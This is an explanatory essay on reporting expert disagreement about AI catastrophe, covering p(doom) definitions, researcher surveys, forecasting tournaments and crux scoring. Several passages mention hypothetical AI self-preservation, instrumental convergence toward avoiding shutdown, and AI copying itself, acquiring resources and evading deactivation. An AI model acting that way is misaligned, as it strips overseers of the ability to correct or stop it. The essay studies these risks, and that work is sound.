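# Reporting expert disagreement about AI catastrophe to the public

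## The problem of reporting divided experts

Researchers who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Their estimates of the probability range from near zero to near certainty. Several surveys have collected such estimates, the largest from thousands of researchers. Anyone reporting the results to the public has to compress them, often into one sentence.

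Reporters can describe expert disagreement accurately in several ways that leave quite different impressions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. A reporter could write that the typical respondent put the risk at 5%, that the average answer was 16%, or, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) does, that expert estimates run from effectively zero to near certainty. The choice now affects what a large audience reads, since such estimates became national news in September 2026, when CBS News (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026) and other outlets covered one researcher's warning.

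### What counts as doom

Such an estimate is usually called a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on it that the wording is deliberately broad because the team cared about any outcome that would effectively end humanity, whether or not everyone died. She also concedes that nobody can tell how much of a respondent's 5% refers to everyone dying and how much to people surviving without power over their future. Shortening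 the result to "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead, especially if the two outcomes bring different causes to mind. In an informal forum poll, *quick polls on agi doom*, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. Twenty-one volunteers cannot represent a field, but even people familiar with the word "doom" evidently use it differently.

Other forecasters have considered a different event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. An AI-designed plague that killed a billion people before the rest recovered would meet only the Institute's definition, while a permanent takeover that killed no one would meet only the survey's.

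Time limits and conditions also vary. One version of the survey question sets a limit of 100 years and another sets none, while the Institute's median of 10% by 2100 applies only if AI capabilities progress rapidly by 2030. Such details are easily lost in reporting. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the September estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

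This problem is worst in lists of famous people's estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%. Scribner reports no percentage from LeCun, only his view that any guess is a wild one and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The same list gives 10–25% for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Amodei spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

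### Point estimates, ranges and disagreement maps

A point estimate is a single number that summarizes a set of answers. It is usually the median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted by size, or the mean, which is their sum divided by their count. A range is a pair of numbers with a stated share of the answers between them.

Suppose five experts estimate the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. The median is 5%, the mean is about 23%, and the middle three estimates range from 1% to 20%. If the most worried expert lowers their estimate from 90% to 30%, the mean drops to about 11%, while the median and the middle range don't change.

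A disagreement map shows where experts stand, how many hold each view, and which beliefs separate them. A bar chart of their answers covers only the first two. The third requires cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate. If an expert puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 40% because she expects superhuman AI within ten years, but would drop to 5% on learning that it was a century away, then timing is a crux for her. A survey that collects only probabilities cannot identify cruxes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey with questions designed to find out why experts disagree.

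Some critics distrust the numbers in any format. Shendruk objects that a figure like 10% sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who puts the risk at 10–20%, partly agrees. In an interview that Scribner quotes, he said that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". In the AI Impacts document, Katja Grace also treats the forecasts as rough but defends publishing them. She argues that researchers' answers refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that every policy on AI already rests on somebody's guess about the future, usually an unstated one. Her first argument holds even if Shendruk is right, because it requires only that many researchers give a probability well above zero. It doesn't justify relying on the difference between 5% and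 10%.

### Disagreement between experts, uncertainty within one

Expert disagreement means differences between the estimates of different experts. Individual uncertainty means how unsure a single expert is. The two come apart easily.

Two experts may both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One has weighed the evidence for years and thinks little could change her estimate. The other has hardly any idea, and might move to 1% or 60% after one good argument. They agree on the number, but the second expert is very uncertain. Another two experts, each of them sure, may say 1% and 50%, so they disagree widely with little individual uncertainty. The range of estimates is 49 points wide for this pair and has no width for the first, so a reader shown the first pair's answers could take 10% for a settled finding. More evidence would help the unsure expert, whereas the confident pair need to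 find the point their disagreement depends on.

Newspapers can blur this further without getting any facts wrong. Hinton's "10% to 20%" looks just like a range across experts, but it describes one person's view.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the distinction into arithmetic. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Lohn describes your position with three numbers that add up to one:

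- C, certainty that a star will come up: 1/6
- N, certainty that it will not: 2/6
- I, ignorance: 3/6

"Belief" in a star is C, or 1/6. Its "Plausibility" is 1 − N, or 4/6, which is the share that the contrary evidence doesn't rule out. The probability uses only the known faces: p = C / (C + N) = 1/3.

The two experts who say 10% could then hold the triplets [0.1, 0.9, 0] and [0.001, 0.009, 0.99]. Both triplets give p = 10%, but a policymaker would want to know which expert was speaking, because the Plausibility of catastrophe is 10% for the confident expert and 99.1% for the other. The second figure is so high because that expert has almost no evidence against catastrophe, though she has even less evidence for it.

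Experts can also give very different probabilities while having the same Belief in catastrophe. Lohn discusses a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. If the concerned group's triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the sceptical group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], their Beliefs would be identical and they would disagree only about the strength of the case against catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups the questions that would show whether this is so, and Lohn thinks from their stated reasons that their Beliefs probably did differ.

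The scheme's formula for p discards ignorance, but a person naming a number may not. If the unsure expert split her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, she would answer 49.6% instead of 10%, so some of the 50% answers in a survey may mean "no idea". Lohn grants that Belief and Plausibility are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and knew of no study that had tried them on AI risk. For now, the surveys measure disagreement much better than they measure individual uncertainty, though one result hints at the latter. When Grace and colleagues had respondents spread 100% across outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, 64% gave some probability to both extremes, so a report that sorted respondents into optimists and pessimists would misdescribe most of them.

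### What paralysis would look like

One worry is that publicising expert disagreement will paralyse people, leaving them unable to reach a usable judgement. In survey data, this paralysis would appear as more "don't know" answers, dismissal of all experts ("they are only guessing, so I ignore them"), or fatalism, the view that nothing anyone does will matter.

These signs do not always indicate paralysis. A person who answers "don't know" when asked for a probability can still know what she wants done, if she would favour the same safety tests at 2% and at 20%. Discounting a speaker who may have something to gain is also a normal part of judging testimony. Axios reports that many people took the September warning as either a blunder or "fear marketing" by a company about to sell shares. Dismissal becomes paralysis when someone rejects every expert, including the sceptics, because they disagree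 with each other.

The word "because" in the definition also matters, as a mathematician's personal account shows. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits to having put off thinking about the subject, despite knowing that many intelligent people were more worried. This could look like paralysis from outside, but Gowers attributes it to fear of the moral responsibilities that a high estimate would bring. Gowers later agreed to advise a new AI safety institute, partly out of uncertainty about how worried to be, then began to read, and still feels "far too uncertain" to press a position on anyone. One blog post is no substitute for data, but this one describes avoidance that did not come from expert disagreement, and uncertainty that did not prevent action. Researchers using a questionnaire without a comparison group could mistake either for paralysis.

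A fall in support for a policy should not count as a sign of paralysis. Every precaution has an action threshold, the probability of harm above which it is worth its cost. If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50, it is worth taking when the probability of harm, p, satisfies p × 50 > 1, so the threshold is 2%. If someone who believed the risk was 10% reads a fair summary of expert views, settles on 1%, and stops supporting the precaution, she has reached a judgement and acted on it. So has someone who stays at 10% but concludes that the policy would not work. A paralysed reader cannot say whether the risk is above or below the threshold and has given up trying. She might still tell a pollster that she supports a ban, out of dread.

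### Three yardsticks

A message about expert opinion therefore needs to be assessed separately on whether people form accurate beliefs, whether they can still reach a judgement, and whether they support a policy.

Nobody can check a belief about the risk itself, so accuracy here mostly means accuracy about what experts think. A common measure is perceived consensus, the level of agreement a member of the public believes exists among experts. Researchers have often tried to correct it with a consensus message, a statement of how many experts agree on a proposition, such as "97% of climate scientists". By this measure, overestimating agreement is as much a mistake as underestimating it. There is no comparable figure for AI researchers' views on the probability of catastrophe, though majorities of them agree on other propositions. For example, 70% of those Grace and colleagues surveyed wanted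 society to give AI safety research more priority.

The opposite error is false balance, which means giving opposing sides equal coverage when experts are not evenly divided. A televised debate between LeCun and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99.99%, could represent both people accurately and still leave viewers thinking that the field is split evenly between two extremes.

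Policy support is the easiest of the three to measure, but also the easiest to misread. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster used different wording, so a difference of a few points between two audiences tells us little unless both answered the same question. Experiments on communication can measure whether a message increases support for regulation, but they can't settle whether that increase is welcome, because that depends on the merits of the regulation.

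A message can teach readers what experts think and still lower their support for strict rules. For example, it is true that half of the AI researchers surveyed put the risk at 5% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the audience gave a median of about 50% before the event, though they were a self-selected group answering a slightly differently worded question more than two years after the researchers. If such people moved towards the researchers' figure, their estimates would fall, and their support for strict rules might fall too. A reader who had assumed that no AI researcher was worried would raise their estimate, and might support strict rules more.

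A sentence such as "the inventors of AI say it may well kill us all" might raise support everywhere but give readers a false picture of the field. A full map of the disagreement could be the most accurate format and still fail to help readers judge the disagreement if they give up halfway through.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Surveys of experts can show how a particular group answers a question worded in a particular way, but not whether the answers are right. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI who are not known to be particularly good at forecasting. Studies of news coverage and official reports show which summaries reach the public, but not how people interpret them.

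Polls can show that people who perceive more agreement among experts also want more regulation, but not which attitude came first. To find that out, researchers need a randomised experiment, in which they randomly assign people to read different messages, or none, and then compare the groups. If every group gets the same data and only the format changes, any difference beyond chance must come from the format. Many of these experiments record people's answers only minutes after they read the message, and the effect may fade.

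The harder problem is applying findings from one topic to another. Much of the experimental work on consensus messages concerns climate change, where experts really are nearly unanimous. An experiment in which people learn that climate scientists agree can show how much perceived consensus matters to them, but not what the same people would do on learning that AI researchers disagree.

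## What surveys of AI researchers found

The largest published set of p(doom) estimates from AI researchers dates from October 2023, when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, conducted another wave in 2024 and said the results were "coming soon", but they do not appear to have been published. A writer who says in late 2026 that AI researchers put the risk at 5% is therefore reporting three-year-old opinions.

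Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them. In a pilot, they found that people offered $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than people offered nothing, so they extended the offer to everyone. They described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting or repelling people with strong views on risk. About 18,500 invitations arrived, and 15% of the recipients took part.

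The respondents research AI, but few specialise in its dangers. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

### Four wordings of the question

Grace and colleagues asked every respondent two questions about the worst outcomes. In one, they asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

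The other question asked for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and came in three randomly assigned versions. The first gave the cause as "future AI advances", the second gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third repeated the first but added "within the next 100 years".

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
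|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| As in the first row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

A reporter could take a point estimate of 5%, 9%, 10% or 19% from this one survey without misquoting it.

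The second row is odd because the people who considered loss of control gave higher answers. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. The 3.2-point gap between the means is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size, and a similar gap appeared in 2022, when the means were 20.5% and 15.7%. Perhaps a specific way for things to go wrong is easier to picture.

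The medians make this effect look bigger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median usually lands on one. The median was 5% when 47% of respondents gave 10% or more, and 10% when 51% did, so a shift of four percentage points in that share doubled the headline figure.

Differences between experts were much larger than differences between wordings. For the first version, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points. The question about an "extremely bad" outcome gives a fuller picture, because Grace and colleagues reported several cut-offs for it:

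- about 42% of respondents gave it less than 5%
- about 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%
- about 28% gave it at least 10% but less than 25%
- about 10% gave it 25% or more

These bands are too coarse to reveal every cluster, but they suggest a long tail of worried researchers more than two opposing camps. Some of the worried researchers were optimistic overall. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these net optimists, about a third of the whole sample, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

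The answer format can also change the impression a survey gives. Michael and colleagues (2022), whose survey Grace and colleagues summarise, asked computational linguists whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed. Someone who puts the chance at 5% could answer either way, depending on what they think "plausible" means.

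Forecast dates varied widely with how the questions were asked. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines outperforming people at every task, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. When they asked about every occupation, it didn't reach 50% until 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways, so the team could not say what caused the gap.

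Karger and colleagues (2023) found a still more extreme case among college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. Grace and colleagues concede that the wording of their questions might have affected their own respondents in a similar way. They expect a smaller effect, partly because AI researchers have quantitative training and partly because those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. The second reason is not very strong, since people can think a lot about AI without comparing 5% with the odds of other disasters.

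### Changes between waves

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016. A journalist who relied on the mean could have written that researchers' fears had dropped by about a third, while one who relied on the median would have found no change to report.

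The answers to the direct questions about extinction support the second journalist. The mean answer to the version about future AI advances barely changed, from 15.7% in 2022 to 16.2% in 2023. The 2023 sample came from six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two had similar opinions to the rest.

The median is not completely stable, either. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked about the same five outcomes in a survey of researchers who had published at the two original conferences. The respondents' median for the worst outcome was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues.

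It is hard to guess how AI progress since October 2023 has changed these answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and concluded that even AI experts had expected too little. Researchers surprised by the speed might have become more worried, although the median risk estimate did not change between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047.

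### The 3% who worry most about existential risk

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. About 3% of answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk.

The two surveys are compatible because the probability a researcher gives to extinction doesn't determine what worries her most. A researcher might give extinction a 5% chance and be certain that AI is already filling social media with fake videos. If she could name only one worry, she might well choose the videos. If every researcher answered that way, the median estimate for extinction would be 5% and nobody would name it as their greatest worry.

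The 2023 survey found the same pattern. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh of the eleven.

Respondents don't seem to rank their worries by multiplying probability by damage, since a 5% chance of extinction would then rank far above fake videos. Some may care less about distant harms, or see nothing they could do about extinction. Others may not fully believe their own 5% estimate. One finding from 2023 fits the idea that researchers see the danger as real but not pressing. Grace and colleagues described to respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI will give people what they ask for rather than what they want. Of those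 who read it, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories and could assign an answer to up to three. Even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6% of answers. Existential risk had 3.4%, "alignment and control" had 4.0% and "disempowerment" had 1.0%. If no answer fell into more than one of these three categories, their total would be 8.4%, just below misinformation at 8.8%. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves add up four categories of bad or careless use to get nearly 25%.

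They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. The 3% figure does not support a conclusion that strong. In the same survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI, but the term usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work, which few would call normal. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

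The UCL survey is good evidence that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. It contains no evidence about how probable they think extinction is, so it can't be used to confirm or correct the 5% estimate.

### The dispute over method

The UCL team object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. In their view, this treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, reveals little about their diversity or uncertainty, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the 2023 survey.

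The complaint about diversity is more justified against the headline median than against the survey, because Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers and asked about many other risks. But a question about extinction makes people consider extinction even if it had never worried them, a problem that an open question avoids.

Katja Grace makes the opposite case for AI Impacts. She writes that the UCL survey was larger but worse in most other respects. It had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for hers, and its authors did not appear to report any effort to reduce or measure bias from people who chose not to respond. They also seem to have excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. O’Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because they count different people:

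| Stage of the UCL survey | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Entered the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |

The missing 20% is the drop between the last two rows. That drop probably occurred because the UCL team analysed only completed surveys from people who had agreed to a consent form.

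About 15% of the people the AI Impacts survey reached responded and about 14% finished, compared with 7.6% who started and 5.3% who finished the UCL survey. Payment may explain much of the difference, since the UCL team offered none. The UCL team also drew on a wider population, the people who wrote some 43,000 AI papers on a preprint server. They included social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields.

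In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but only 15% of the researchers contacted responded. If every nonrespondent would have given less than 5%, the true share would be only about 9%. Nonrespondents are very unlikely to be that uniform, but their views could still differ enough from respondents' views to make the 58% figure a poor estimate for the whole group.

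AI Impacts has some evidence on whether differences in who responded skewed the results. Concerned researchers might have been more willing to take part, but the median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Few people quit over the mention of extinction, since 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied for their first degree in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have lowered the result.

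These checks make it unlikely that a few worried enthusiasts produced the 5% median, but they don't rule out a moderate bias. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to respond. The UCL team reports no comparable checks and acknowledges that people who respond to such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

### Asking other experts

People who publish conference papers are only one possible panel of experts. In 2022, Karger and colleagues held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which they asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The participants were 88 superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting geopolitical events; 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks; and 15 experts on existential risk in general.

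In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk put a similar question to the leaders in AI safety and related fields who were due to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

| Group | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
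| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| Authors of AI papers | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

The highest median is about 66 times the lowest, partly because the questions differed. The tournament's question covered only extinction, while the last two rows include permanent disempowerment. The safety leaders' question did not mention AI, so their 25% also includes nuclear war and engineered plagues. One of the leaders put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely.

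But the choice of expert clearly mattered in the tournament, where the four groups considered the same outcome in the same year, yet the general existential risk experts' median was more than twelve times the superforecasters'.

Each group was selected in some way. People who attend a summit about preventing extinction usually take the danger seriously already, as its organisers acknowledged, and everyone in the published sample gave an estimate of at least 5%. Selection may work the other way among conference authors, because people convinced that AI research leads to disaster have a good reason not to do it.

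Superforecasters have no such stake in the subject, which is a reason to trust their low figure. However, Todd found that they underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. Extinction is a different question, so this doesn't show that they are wrong about it, but it weakens the case for trusting their record on this topic.

Grace and colleagues give the tournament's AI experts' median as 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. The interval shows how precisely a small sample estimates the group's median, but readers could mistake it for the range of the experts' opinions. With more participants, it would shrink even if they disagreed just as much. Similarly, the confidence interval for the forecasts of machine intelligence was narrower in the 2023 survey than in 2022 because the sample was larger, not because researchers had come to agree.

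The middle half of the safety leaders' estimates ran from 14% to 50%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but a second group gave 50% or more, including nine people who gave at least 70%. The mean of 34% falls between the two groups.

### When experts split into two groups

A 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found a much sharper split. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report the views of 350 foreign policy experts on who will be able to develop the most advanced AI in 2035. Of the respondents, 46% expected a few actors to keep this ability to themselves, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few chose anything in between. The survey did not cover the probability of catastrophe, but this split is a clear example of a problem that could affect any expert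 survey.

Suppose the experts had answered on a scale from 0 (complete concentration) to 10 (the widest possible spread), and the two groups had chosen 2 and 8. The mean would be about 5.2, which suggests that experts expect a moderate spread, though hardly any of them do. The median would be 8, which is the larger group's answer and would not reflect the other 46%. If 5% of the experts moved from 8 to 2, the median would drop to 2, while the mean would barely change.

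Brandt and Segal suggest that the experts are split because they disagree about what better AI will require. One group probably expects it to keep requiring more data and computing power, which only a few can afford, while the other expects technical breakthroughs that make advanced AI smaller and cheaper. This is Brandt and Segal's interpretation, but readers would learn much more from it than from an average. The same experts agreed on other matters. For example, over 80% expected the governance of AI to be fragmented.

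### Whether to slow down

Some surveys ask researchers what they think should happen. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster, and 16% much faster. Slightly more respondents chose faster progress than slower progress.

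Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced systems. This doesn't establish a rise from the 35% in 2023, because the 2023 question was about AI progress in general, included no option to stop, and asked what would make people optimistic rather than what they would support. A researcher could favour slowing the most advanced systems while welcoming faster progress in medical AI. Sandle's article is also a news report of someone else's survey, so the figure is weak evidence of a trend until the original questions and sample can be compared with those of 2023.

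Researchers have also expressed their views by signing statements. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. We can't tell from this number how many of their colleagues saw the statement and declined to sign. Someone could also support developing the tools to slow down without wanting to use them yet.

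Support for slower progress is also not a reliable proxy for a high p(doom). In 2023, 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and 35% wanted slower progress, but these may not be the same people. One researcher may want slower progress because of unemployment or misinformation, while another may fear extinction but think a slowdown would only give the lead to someone more reckless.

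## What the experts disagree about

A researcher who gives a p(doom) of 1% may never have heard the arguments for concern. Or she may know them well but expect slower progress, or less harm from equally capable machines, than a colleague who says 30%. A reporter could reasonably give less weight to sceptics who hadn't heard the arguments, but not to those who had studied them and remained unconvinced.

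### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics. About ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field was also in. Respondents rated how much they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew eight technical terms. Field drew the statements from objections raised in 42 earlier interviews.

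People who thought that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives" were also more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. On the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view, sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

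Field concludes that experts cluster into these two viewpoints, but bases this on correlations between responses to different statements, not a count of people in each camp. Many respondents must have held a mixture. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. These views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

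The less concerned respondents also knew less about AI safety research. One of the eight terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Another term was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

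Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the data are too weak to support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry could also lead people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. And the few safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks as part of their job, could account for much of the pattern.

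Field also tried to change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages, including a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a news article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Opinions barely moved, whichever passage people read. But only 87 people, about 22 per passage, continued past this stage, and each spent a few minutes reading. A sceptic who had weeks to consider the arguments might react differently.

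### Eight weeks of argument

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters spent four months exchanging arguments, with incentives to share their best ones, but neither group materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Critics replied that many participants had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk, and that few of the experts could present it well.

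To test this, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller and more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved the concerned experts.

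Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Each had to summarise the other's position, and then the two looked for cruxes. Between calls they argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the end, both groups could list the other side's best arguments much as that side would have listed them. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly moved:

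| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way, and only about 34% clearly reported that anyone had changed their beliefs. Still, the AI project makes it hard to maintain that sceptics doubt the risk only because they haven't heard the arguments. The main reservation is that most of its sceptics were superforecasters, not AI researchers, and a machine-learning professor who has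 never heard of instrumental convergence might be easier to persuade.

### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about whether a particular event would happen by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened.

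A good crux needs more than a dramatic effect. If AIs killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic would raise her estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%. But she gave those incidents only a 0.25% chance, so she didn't expect to learn much from waiting to see. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore scored each question by its "value of information", which is the amount by which a person expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty:

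Value of information = H(now) − [P(yes) × H(if yes) + P(no) × H(if no)]

Here H measures how uncertain someone is about catastrophe. If they give it a probability p, then H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0% or 100% and greatest when p is 50%.

In one example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. Her uncertainty, calculated with base-10 logarithms, is 0.217 now and would average 0.213 once she knows the answer. Learning the answer would therefore remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average. Even with that small reduction, the question would have ranked among the concerned group's best.

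A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how far an answer would bring two people together. The best question by this measure asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Take two participants with the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

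| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that testers will find the abilities. Neither result would bring the two into agreement, but the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point narrower than today. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, learning the answer would be expected to remove 5.35% of their disagreement. Most of that reduction comes from the case in which testers don't find the abilities and Yael becomes slightly less worried.

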